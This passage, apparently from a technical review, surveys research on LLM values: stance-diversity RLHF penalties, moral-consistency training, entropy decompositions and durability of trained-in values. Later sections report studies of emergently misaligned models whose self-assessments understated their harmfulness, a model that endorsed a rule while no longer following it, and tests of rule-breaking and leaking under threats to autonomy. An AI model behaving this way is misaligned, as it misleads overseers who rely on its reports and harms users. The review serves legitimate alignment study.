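The solution is easiest to find by starting from the ordinary RLHF optimum. Moving away from that optimum to another distribution $\pi$ costs exactly $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The new penalty depends only on how often each perspective appears, so there is nothing to gain from changing the relative odds of two answers that share a perspective. What remains is to choose $p$ so as to minimise

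$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) + \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

Setting the derivative to zero makes $\ln p$ a weighted average of $\ln p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ and $\ln q$, up to a constant:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Take the earlier example, in which the reference model splits 55/45, the reward favours the first answer by 0.1 and the KL weight is 0.01. Suppose that the two answers express different perspectives and the target is an even split:

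| Weight on the stance penalty | Probability of the favoured perspective |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary RLHF) | 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 99.4% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 1 | 52.5% |

In ordinary RLHF, the probability of the less-rewarded perspective approaches zero as the KL weight does. With a fixed stance penalty, that probability stays above zero, but it can still be small if the reward gap is large compared with the penalty.

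In practice nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it with judges. One model decides which prompts bear on the chosen dimension. The model in training writes eight answers to each prompt, and a second judge places each relevant answer on the seven-point scale. A running tally tracks $\hat p(s)$, the recent frequency of each score $s$. An answer with score $s$ receives a bonus of $\kappa(\ln q(s) - \ln \hat p(s))$, which is larger the rarer that score has been relative to $q(s)$.

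Dierking and colleagues tried this in two runs on a Llama 3 model, with a KL weight of 0.01 and a stance weight of 1. Each run rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another. The first run rewarded the pole that favours competition and achievement, and its average probability rose from 43% to 97%. The KL divergence from the target on attitudes to hierarchy fell from 0.58 to 0.24. The second run rewarded the pole that favours enjoyment over restraint, and its average probability rose from 82% to 91%. The KL divergence from the target on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second result is weaker partly because many questions about individualism also involve enjoyment, so the two objectives conflicted.

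Two runs are a small test, and the same judge supplied the training signal and scored the results. The runs show that a developer can, at least to some extent, pursue a reward on one question while preserving a mix of views on another. They don't show whether the model stays steerable, which the team leaves to future work.

The method also differs from the theory, because the formula sets a mix of answers for each prompt, while the tally pools answers across all the prompts on a dimension. A model could therefore meet an even target by always deferring to authority on half the questions and always challenging it on the other half. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, because a user who repeats a question doesn't usually want a different opinion each time.

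## Training for consistent moral verdicts

Dierking and colleagues' method lets a developer choose the mix of stances a model expresses. Another approach rewards a model for arguing well, whatever verdict it reaches, on the assumption that a model that argues better will also judge better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested that assumption on moral dilemmas. Their model's verdicts became much steadier, but its judgment did not improve on any of their other measures.

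### A tournament of arguments

They started from Gemma-4 E4B, a small instruct model from Google that reasons before it answers, and trained it by reinforcement learning:

1. A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from novels by Hugo, Austen, Melville and Dostoevsky and translated each into logical statements. A logic solver kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both.
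2. The small model wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical framework. There were five frameworks, including utilitarianism and care ethics, which made 780 prompts in all.
3. The same model then acted as judge. It compared all 28 pairs of answers and picked the better argument in each. It saw every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie.
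4. The wins and ties gave each answer a strength score. Training made an answer more probable if it scored above the average of the other seven, and less probable if it scored below. A KL penalty held the model near its starting point.

The strength scores $s_i$ come from a standard formula for contests that can end in a tie:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}$$

The constant $\nu$ is greater than 1, which leaves some probability for ties. If $\nu$ were 2, two equally strong answers would each win a third of the time and tie in the remaining third.

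This reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict is right, or on whether it stays the same when the options are reordered. The logic solver doesn't help with the verdict either, because it confirms that the two duties conflict but cannot represent that one matters more.

The small model judged arguments reasonably well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave it 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. When it chose the same argument regardless of which was shown first, its choice matched the human ratings 78.5% of the time. The match rate was 55% where people were almost evenly split and 93% where they had a strong preference.

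### Steadier verdicts, no better judgment

The team tested the model before and after training, using three sets of questions that were not in the training data. In MoralChoice, which Scherrer, Shi and colleagues built in 2023 for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, a model chooses between two actions. In its 680 ambiguous scenarios, neither action is clearly better. ELEPHANT contains everyday requests for advice, often about a quarrel. Its test of moral sycophancy presents each conflict from both sides and measures how often the model agrees with whoever is telling the story. In MORABLES, the model identifies the moral of a fable, and its answers can be checked against a key.

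The team also tried putting four worked examples into the untrained model's prompt, either chosen at random or chosen to discourage the fault in question:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Random examples | Targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with option order, ambiguous scenarios | 14.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Verdict changes with option order, clear scenarios | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.4% | 0.9% |
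| Indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% | 48.8% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 81.4% | 29.0% |
| Correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | not comparable | not comparable |

Training more than halved the reversals on ambiguous scenarios and made the advice far more direct. The model also identified scenarios as ambiguous slightly more often than before (19.1% compared with 16.0%), so these changes did not come from overlooking ambiguity. But it was about as likely as before to side with both parties to the same quarrel, and it got fewer fables right.

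The drop in reversals may partly reflect more consistent sampling. The team sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7, so two answers can differ by chance, as with refusal flips. Suppose order has no effect on a model's answers, and it picks the same action 92% of the time. About 15% of answer pairs will then disagree (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). If it picks that action 96.5% of the time, the figure falls to about 7%. More consistent sampling could therefore explain the whole drop, even if the effect of order hasn't changed. Taking several samples in each order would separate the two effects.

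De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues use order reversals to measure consistency and sycophancy to measure validity, meaning whether a judgment is any good. But the sycophancy test also measures a kind of consistency, because a model that tells each party to a quarrel that they are in the right contradicts itself, just as it does when it changes its verdict because the options are swapped. Training made the model's verdicts more stable when the order of the options changed but did not affect their stability when the narrator changed. Consistency under one kind of rewording is therefore poor evidence of consistency under another.

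The evidence that the model became easier to sway is weaker than the evidence that it became more decisive, because it rests on framing acceptance alone. Each model scored its own answers for framing acceptance. When the larger Gemma model rescored the same answers, it judged that 54.3% accepted the framing before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose in both sets of scores, but the larger model flagged eight to ten times as many answers. These included nearly all the answers the small model had flagged, so the larger model mostly applied a stricter standard. The increase is probably real, but nobody has checked these labels against human judgment.

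The drop on fables is also small, but its confidence interval excludes zero (a loss of 1.5 to 4.8 points), and scoring the answers requires no judge. However, the answer key accepts only one moral per fable, even when more than one is defensible.

### Why decisiveness came without better judgment

The tournament seems to have taught the model a way of writing. In its second pass through the dilemmas, the model used "must" and "should" much more often than in the first (by about one standard deviation), and "because" and "although" less often. Most of these changes matched what the judge had rewarded, and "must" and "should" earned the largest reward of any feature the team measured. The shift went in the same direction under almost every framework, so the model had not simply become more Kantian or more utilitarian. Its answers also grew from 780 to 1,078 words, despite a length penalty.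 The penalty compared each answer only with the other seven, so it had no effect when all eight grew together.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to build on is the one the user has already supplied. They did not test whether the model accepts the user's framing more often as it becomes more decisive during training. The results with worked examples partly fit this idea, because those prompts made the model both the most direct and the most willing to accept the user's framing. But the targeted examples also cut sycophancy from 45.3% to 26.8%, so a model can become both more decisive and less sycophantic.

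Training made the model more consistent at answering moral questions but less consistent at comparing arguments. When the trained model judged the human-written arguments again, swapping their order reversed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. Results from only one of these tasks would therefore have been misleading about the other.

The team repeated the training twice, changing one design choice each time. One run used synthetic dilemmas, and in the other the reward shaped the model's reasoning as well as its visible answer. In both, reversals fell almost as much as in the main run, and sycophancy ended about four points higher. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. All three runs trained the same small model and used it as its own judge, so the results don't establish whether a larger model or an independent judge would produce the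 same result.

### Where the variation comes from

In the original MoralChoice survey, Scherrer and colleagues looked at how answers varied between wordings as well as between samples. They gave each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options. For the ambiguous scenarios, they drew ten samples per form at a temperature of 1.

Let $p_z$ be a model's probabilities for the two actions when the question has form $z$, and let $\bar p$ be the average over the six forms. The entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

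$$H(\bar p) = \operatorname{mean}_z H(p_z) + \operatorname{mean}_z D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The first part is the answer entropy that remains when the wording is fixed. The second is the extra entropy that comes from changing the wording. Scherrer and colleagues' consistency score is 1 minus this second part.

Most models were close to undecided on ambiguous scenarios, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had an average entropy of about 0.7 bits (0.49 nats) over all question forms, which corresponds to an 80/20 split. Different behaviours can produce a similar figure. A model that favours one action 80% of the time in every form has an entropy of 0.72 bits, all of it within forms. A model that is certain in every form, but picks the other action in one of the six, has an entropy of 0.65 bits, all of it between forms. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and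 Scherrer, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a model that always picks the first option looks highly certain in any one form but has no stable preference between the actions.

Four of the seven models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were certain and consistent, and agreed closely with each other. In one scenario, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. All four models gave refusing an average probability of at least 75% across the six forms.

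Scherrer and colleagues suggested that training on human preferences had instilled these views. This is plausible, but their survey can't establish it. Every model in it had already been fine-tuned, so there was no base model for comparison, and the decisive models also tended to be the largest in their families. One of the seven, Flan-T5-XL, had been tuned only on academic tasks, without preference training.

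### Are base models more consistent?

A year later, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* and found the base models more consistent. Using questions on more than 300 topics, they tested whether a model's answers matched across paraphrases of one question and across different questions about the same topic. Both scores are distances between probability distributions over the answers. Zero means the distributions are identical, and 0.46 is the maximum when there are two possible stances.

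Across topics in the United States, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model had an average topic inconsistency of 0.19, compared with 0.12 for its base model and 0.29 for human participants. The chat model's inconsistency also varied far more from topic to topic. It was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, compared with about 0.2 and 0.1 for the base model. On paraphrases, the Llama 3 chat model was more consistent than its base model, while the other chat models were less consistent than theirs.

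This looks like the opposite of what Scherrer and colleagues found. Much of the conflict disappears once one considers what the studies compare:

| Study | What changes between questions | What it compares | Score of a model that is always 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues | template and option order | probabilities, with entropy reported separately | perfectly consistent, but uncertain |
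| Moore and colleagues | paraphrase, or a different question on the same topic | probabilities | perfectly consistent |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | option order | sampled verdicts | reverses half the time |

Even a thoughtful person may be inconsistent by Moore and colleagues' topic measure. Someone can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal. A model with that view could answer each question identically in every wording, so it would be consistent in Scherrer and colleagues' sense but inconsistent across the topic. Controversial topics probably leave more room for such distinctions. Moore and colleagues expected less agreement across a topic than across paraphrases.

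The measure also makes undecided models look more consistent. Suppose a base model supports a policy with probability 0.6 on one question and 0.4 on a related one, while a fine-tuned model goes from 0.98 to 0.02. Both models change their leading answer, but the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for opposite ones, is 0.03 for the base model and 0.86 for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning usually concentrates a model's probabilities, so it can turn a slight disagreement between two answers into a nearly complete reversal. This may explain some of the extra inconsistency on paraphrases, where a difference in meaning can't be the reason.

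The two findings are therefore compatible. Fine-tuned models can answer a particular question more firmly and still answer related questions less consistently. A fair test of base models would report entropy as well as consistency, to distinguish models that consistently favor one answer from those that are consistently split between answers.

### Total entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information

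The same split of entropy has a different meaning when the scenario changes instead of the wording. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, applied it to 32 open instruct models. The models faced variants of the trolley problem in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. There were 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as sparing more people or sparing the young. The team read off the probabilities of "Case 1" and "Case 2" directly and defined

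$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[p])}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(p)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \underbrace{I(X;Y)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

where $X$ is the scenario and $Y$ the choice. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the scenario is fixed. Mutual information is how much the scenario determines the choice. Three imaginary models that each face two scenarios show the difference, in bits:

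| Model | Chooses Case 1 in scenario A | Chooses Case 1 in scenario B | Total | Conditional | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Decides by scenario | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks Case 1 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling one scenario repeatedly can reveal only the conditional part of the entropy. This would separate the undecided model from the other two, but it could not distinguish a model that weighs each scenario from one that always gives the same reply. High mutual information is usually desirable when the dilemmas differ, because they call for different choices, but it is a fault when only the wording changes.

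Kwon and colleagues found that confidence varied more from model to model than from one moral dimension to another. Gemma models were mostly confident and Llama models mostly less so, whatever the dilemma was about. In the human survey that the team used for comparison, by contrast, respondents strongly favoured saving more lives but were divided on whether the car should swerve or stay on course. If a model is equally confident on both questions, much of that confidence probably comes from how its developers built and trained it. The team tested the models as released, so they could not separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of architecture or size.

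They then used dropout to make the models noisier, randomly removing 5% or 10% of the attention weights while the models answered. Total entropy and mutual information rose, while conditional entropy hardly changed. At the 10% rate, the choices of 24 of the 32 models moved closer to average human preferences. For Llama-3.1-70B, the distance from those preferences fell from 0.70 to 0.55.

In Kwon and colleagues' decomposition, conditional entropy, which measures confidence about a given dilemma, stayed the same on average, while the models' choices came to depend more on the scenario. This casts doubt on their conclusion that reducing overconfidence brings models closer to people. One possible explanation is that some models had leaned toward one of the two case numbers regardless of who was in the road, and that the noise weakened this tendency. Swapping the two cases in every scenario would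 test this explanation.

### What temperature does to value tests

Raising the temperature always flattens a model's probabilities, but two studies from September 2026 seem to disagree about whether this changes the results of tests of values.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, tested 20 models on about 220 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Half contrast religious with secular values, and half contrast obedience with personal freedom. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or freedom side. They tested eleven of the models at both temperature zero and the temperature recommended by the developers, and no model's score differed significantly between the two. The models' ranking also hardly changed, with an agreement of 0.962 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0.5 is the average for two random rankings.

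In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions. The models answered under 300 combinations of language, wording and format, with no persona or with one of five political personas. The team used the probabilities of the answers to calculate each expected position on the compass. They defined the ideological signal as how far apart a model's average positions are under the different personas. They examined the effect of temperature on this signal only in the four largest models, where the signal fell steadily as the temperature rose from 0 to 2.

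A simplified example shows how both results can be right. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and at temperature 1 a model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.9. On a test like GYROval, it leans toward the secular side on 60 questions out of 100 and away from it on the other 40. On a political test, one persona makes it lean left on every question and another makes it lean right.

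| Temperature | Secular share of answers | Gap between the two personas | Two samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 82% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 63% |

From temperature 0 to 1, the secular share falls by only two points, because the changes on the 60 questions mostly cancel those on the 40. The gap between the personas falls by 20 points, because flattening moves both toward the middle. Agreement between samples also falls considerably, but a score based on shares of answers does not show this drop.

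GYROval found no significant difference, but this is therefore only weak evidence that temperature doesn't change individual answers. Didenko and colleagues say that detecting a three-point difference typically takes about 1,000 questions, and they had 112 for each pair of values, so the test would probably have missed a two-point shift anyway. Their results do support using either temperature setting to rank models. The model's assigned role mattered far more than temperature. Models chose the secular or freedom side in 80% of answers when they judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted as an agent, although each role had its own set of scenarios, which may explain some of the gap.

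The falling signal in the political study measures how well personas separate a model's answers, which is closer to steerability than to the strength of the model's own opinions. Some decline is also inevitable, because at a high enough temperature every persona would choose among the options at random.

Debevc and colleagues also separated the variation within a fixed prompt from the variation between prompts. As the temperature fell, variation within prompts shrank, variation between prompts grew, and the total stayed roughly constant. To see why, suppose a nearly undecided model has a margin of 0.5 for "agree" under half of the wordings and a margin of 0.5 for "disagree" under the other half. At temperature 1, it agrees 62% of the time under the first half and 38% under the second. The variance of its answers is 0.25, of which 0.235 lies within wordings and 0.015 between them. At temperature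 zero, it always agrees under the first half and always disagrees under the second. The variance is still 0.25, but all of it now lies between wordings.

Lowering the temperature had much less effect on the Gemma models than on the Qwen models. Debevc and colleagues suspect that post-training left Gemma overconfident, so its probabilities were already concentrated.

In GYROval, a typical model gave the same answer in about 99.5% of repeated runs at temperature zero. Didenko and colleagues did not reword the English questions, however, so that figure can't show how many answers would have stayed the same if the questions had been reworded.

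## Whether trained-in values survive later training

An answer that is steady under resampling and rewording can still change when the model is trained further. Durability is how well a trained-in value survives later training on other data. It matters because developers usually keep training a model after teaching it a value, and their customers may fine-tune it again. If unsteady answers indicate a weakly learned value, later training should mostly remove the values whose answers varied most beforehand.

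### Compassion for animals, followed by chat or code

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, taught a model compassion for animals and then gave copies of it different kinds of further training:

1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 3,000 synthetic documents that associate AI systems with concern for animals. Training on documents between pretraining and chat training is known as midtraining.
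2. They gave two copies SFT on 5,000 examples each, with the same settings. One copy learned from Dolly, a set of general instructions and answers, and the other from Magicoder, a set of programming tasks.
3. They trained two more copies by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on 1,500 prompts each, one with general requests and one with Magicoder.

Their main benchmark, ANIMA, contains requests that affect animals, often without the user raising the subject. A judge model marks each answer as passing or failing on up to 13 points, such as whether it acknowledges that an animal can feel pain. The average scores were:

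| Model | 30 English questions | 84 questions in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| After the compassion documents | 60.2% | 38.6% |
| Then helpfulness SFT | 35.7% | 22.9% |
| Then coding SFT | 65.2% | 48.6% |
| Then helpfulness GRPO | 15.4% | not given |
| Then coding GRPO | 30.3% | not given |

Helpfulness SFT lowered scores on the English questions by an average of 24.6 points, or 1.12 times the standard deviation of the drops on individual questions (Cohen's d = 1.12). Coding SFT made no significant difference (d = −0.19, p = 0.31). The paper describes the helpfulness model as falling below the "untrained base model", but that base model had already been trained on the compassion documents and lacked only SFT and reinforcement learning.

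The comparison doesn't include the original Llama. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), an earlier study of the same documents, found that the original Llama scored 10.2% on an older, 26-question version of ANIMA, and 17–20% after general SFT with no compassion documents. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the 35.7% probably still reflects some of the taught compassion. Measuring how much would require giving the original Llama the same Dolly and Magicoder training.

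An ANIMA score also depends on how a model writes. In one question, a farmer is considering culling wild horses. The helpfulness model recommended culling and fencing, gave a cost per head and scored 0%. The coding model also listed culling first, but it mentioned ethical concerns, discussed fertility control and scored 100%. Training that encourages brief, practical answers would lower the score even if the model's priorities stayed the same.

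Some of the drop also looks like general damage to the model. About 10% of the helpfulness model's answers in a small sample were garbled. On control questions, which test whether a model withholds moral concern from things that plainly cannot feel, the helpfulness model scored 22%, compared with 56% before SFT and 78% for the coding model. Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect a broad loss of ability.

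A second benchmark, MORU, covers moral uncertainty more generally, but its results are hard to interpret. On its 67 English questions, the coding model beat the helpfulness model by 25.5 points, but in a separate run that also included Malay and Hindi, its lead in English was only 2.8 points. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ANIMA gap was more consistent, at 32.1 points in a second run on the English questions.

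### Interference or suppression

Seawell and colleagues explain the difference between helpfulness and coding by overlap in internal representations, which they did not measure. Answering general requests involves giving advice and opinions, so it may use the same representations as compassion, while programming uses mostly separate ones.

The reinforcement-learning results fit this explanation only partly. Helpfulness training lowered the score more than coding did, as overlap predicts, but coding GRPO still halved it. Seawell and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model more per example, and that neither reward model rewarded concern about animals. The two runs used different reward models, so the gap between them may not come from the subject of the training data. The earlier study also found the opposite ranking of methods. There, SFT greatly reduced compassion,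 while GRPO with an OpenAssistant reward model, like the one in the helpfulness run, did not.

The experiment used only two kinds of data, so it can't show whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or coding training does unusually little harm. A third group, trained on mathematics for instance, would help tell which.

Compassion might also still be present in the helpfulness model but no longer affect its answers. Seawell and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, although elsewhere they write that helpfulness training overwrites moral reasoning. The best evidence for suppression comes from other behaviours:

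- *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their own output. They could still use them to predict text in which the rules appeared, and lost that ability only after much longer fine-tuning.
- *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) traces refusal through the layers of a safety-trained model after fine-tuning on harmless Alpaca data. The signal for refusing still rose in the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher.
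- Cao and colleagues, whose probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals had weakened, found that the loss of separation just before the answer was gradual. It tracked how much refusal had weakened, not which dataset had weakened it.

Nobody has run a comparable test on the compassion model. One could tell the helpfulness model to consider the animals' interests and see whether its score returned to 60%, or count how many of the original documents it had to be retrained on before its score recovered. Rapid recovery would be evidence of suppression, as it was when Dierking and colleagues restored steerability with recognition questions. But a model can follow an instruction to be compassionate without having learned compassion, so the original Llama would need the same test.

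The earlier study gives another reason for caution about what the score measures. Brazilek and Tidmarsh taught compassion to one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with documents and to another with questions and answers. They then trained both on general instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Later examples | Taught with documents | Taught with questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
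| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The large lead from the documents disappeared. Both scores also rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, although the new data taught nothing about animals. The model may have recovered a suppressed value, or it may have become better at writing the kind of answer the judge rewards.

Neither study reports entropy, margins or sampling stability before the later training. Seawell and colleagues sampled three answers to each ANIMA question but analysed only the averages.

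### Teaching traits to Gemini 3 Flash

Training on documents may work better when it is followed by training on chats that demonstrate the value. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes an attempt to do this with Gemini 3 Flash. The team started with a short list of desired traits and generated imitation blog posts, emails, research papers and forum threads about a world in which Gemini has those traits. For the chats, the team gave a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a description of the relevant trait, and it wrote answers that showed the trait without mentioning it. The team removed the description before training Flash on those answers, so that Flash would learn to show the trait unprompted.

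The training chats were single requests for difficult advice. The tests were deliberately different:

- A simulated therapy client with delusions tries over several turns to get the model to confirm them.
- The model works with software tools under pressure to break a rule in order to reach a target.
- The model handles emails while facing a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy, and could respond by leaking information.
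- An auditor model spends five turns trying to make it violate a particular trait, changing tactics as it goes.

Chat training improved performance on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. Document training helped on most of them and often added to the effect of chat training. Early models trained on documents could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation. The chat demonstrations were therefore the most dependable part of the method.

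The team also learned that examples that are sensible individually can together teach the wrong lesson. After training on chats meant to teach it when to ask for clarification, a model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team searched the data for overused patterns, had a model critique and rewrite each example, and mixed the new chats with ordinary training data. They believe that starting from a pretrained model and explaining how the traits trade off against each other also helped. They did not test most of these choices separately, so it isn't clear which ones made the traits carry over to unfamiliar situations.

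No training stage followed the trait chats, so even if their effect holds up in unfamiliar situations, it may not survive further training. The effect of the documents did have to survive chat training, which is a limited test of durability. The team reports no entropy, margins or sampling stability at any stage.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a more direct durability test of the same general method. It compares two versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained on chats showing the desired behaviour and the other on documents first and then on such chats. After further training on unrelated, harmless data, the version that had seen the documents lost much less of the behaviour. This was a single run, and the later data consisted of the model's own reasoning, which should change the model less than another writer's answers would. The use of chats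 and the gentler later data both differ from Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, and could explain why the advantage of documents did not disappear as it did in theirs.

### Endorsing a rule without following it

Conflicting data can quickly undo document training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading runs. The clerk can follow a charter that shares out the work fairly, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the right choice under the charter.

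When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In a second version, the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. That model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions recalled the charter and endorsed it at about the same rate, so asking them about their values would have revealed almost none of the change.

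Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the charter's crew cost. The first version kept choosing it as the price rose, while the second abandoned it more and more often. This is a useful way to measure a preference's strength by how much pressure it takes to change a choice. However, the conflicting examples were part of the same fine-tuning run, so the team could not have measured that strength beforehand and used it to predict the loss of the preference. Most of their results also come from one run per condition.

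### Realigning misaligned models

Later training can also remove harmful behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff made three sizes of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained each model again on correct answers to the same questions or on secure code.

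At each stage they measured three things on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. For harmfulness, they sampled ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts and kept only the most harmful one. For intentions, the models chose between harmless and harmful courses of action in hypothetical situations. For self-assessment, the models rated how harmful they were, with no examples of their own behaviour to go on. The averages over the three model sizes were:

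| Measure | Trivia, misaligned | Trivia, realigned | Code, misaligned | Code, realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All three measures rose with misalignment and fell with realignment. Across the 15 models, including the originals, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's description of itself can serve as a warning sign, alongside tests of its behaviour.

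A model's self-assessment is a less reliable warning of harmful behaviour after realignment. In the full-size trivia model, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that in the two smaller trivia models it fell only from about 0.67 to 0.56, while their self-rated harmfulness ended no higher than about 0.21. Their self-assessments indicated that they were mostly harmless although much of the harmful behaviour remained, which would have misled a developer using them to check whether realignment had worked.

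Judging each prompt by the worst of its ten answers may exaggerate how much harm remained after realignment. Suppose realignment reduces the chance of a harmful answer from 50% to 10% on every prompt. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. Analysing all ten answers would reveal the larger drop and show which prompts had the least stable answers before realignment. Vaugrante and colleagues scored all ten but analysed only the worst, and they did not measure entropy or margins, so their study can't show whether realignment first removed the harmful behaviours that had appeared least consistently.

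### Does early instability predict later loss?

No published study appears to have tested this prediction directly on values. A direct test would measure how stable a model's answers to many value-laden questions are, train the model on something else, and check whether the least stable answers changed most.

The arithmetic of margins explains why the prediction is plausible and how it could fail. Take two values, A and B, for which a model favours the trained answer by margins of 4 and 1. The percentages are the chance of sampling that answer at temperature 1:

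| Value | Before later training | Both margins fall by 2 | A falls by 5, B is unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (98%) | 2 (88%) | −1 (27%) |
| B | 1 (73%) | −1 (27%) | 1 (73%) |

If later training pushes equally on both values, the less stable one is lost first, but if the new data conflicts only with A, the more stable value, then A is lost first. Stability therefore predicts loss better when values differ more in their margins than in how hard later training pushes on them. The contrast between helpfulness and coding suggests that differences in how hard training pushes can be large.

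Two studies of skills and facts come close to testing whether trained-in values survive later training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models on general text, then trained them on a specialised subject such as music, and finally on another such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included part of the music data. Right after the music stage, the two groups had nearly the same loss on held-out music text, but the models with early exposure forgot less during the chemistry stage.

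In a second experiment, every model trained on the same total amount of music data. Moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after the music stage but better at it after the chemistry stage. A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss after the music stage would have chosen the one whose music performance fell more during the chemistry stage.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear network, in which training changes a weight only if the data activates that weight's feature. Early exposure to music lets the network form separate features for it. Chemistry data doesn't activate these features, so later training on chemistry doesn't change them. Without early exposure, the network has to store what it learns about music in features it also uses for other subjects, and chemistry training then overwrites them. This makes the overlap explanation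 precise, but only for a model much simpler than a real one.

They compare whole models, using loss instead of sampling stability. This doesn't rule out that, within one model, later training changes the less certain answers first.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the identifier codes of biomedical terms before fine-tuning it on them. They asked the model for each code 50 times at temperature 1 and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. Latent knowledge strongly predicted which new facts the model would learn, and how quickly.

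Latent knowledge did not predict which facts the model would lose. In one set, the model gave 43 codes correctly at the start and got 24 of them wrong at some point during training. It lost facts with latent knowledge at 0.86 times the rate of the others, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 4.65, so the data are compatible with a large effect in either direction. The measure is also poorly suited to this question. A model that gives the right code at temperature zero will usually give it at least once in 50 samples, so nearly all 43 facts may have counted as latent knowledge. Comparing facts that were right 20 times out of 50 with facts that were right every time would be more informative.

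The model lost facts that were included in the fine-tuning data at about a tenth of the rate of the others, and no other factor clearly mattered. If values behave the same way, a few examples that rehearse a value during later training could matter more than how stable it was beforehand.

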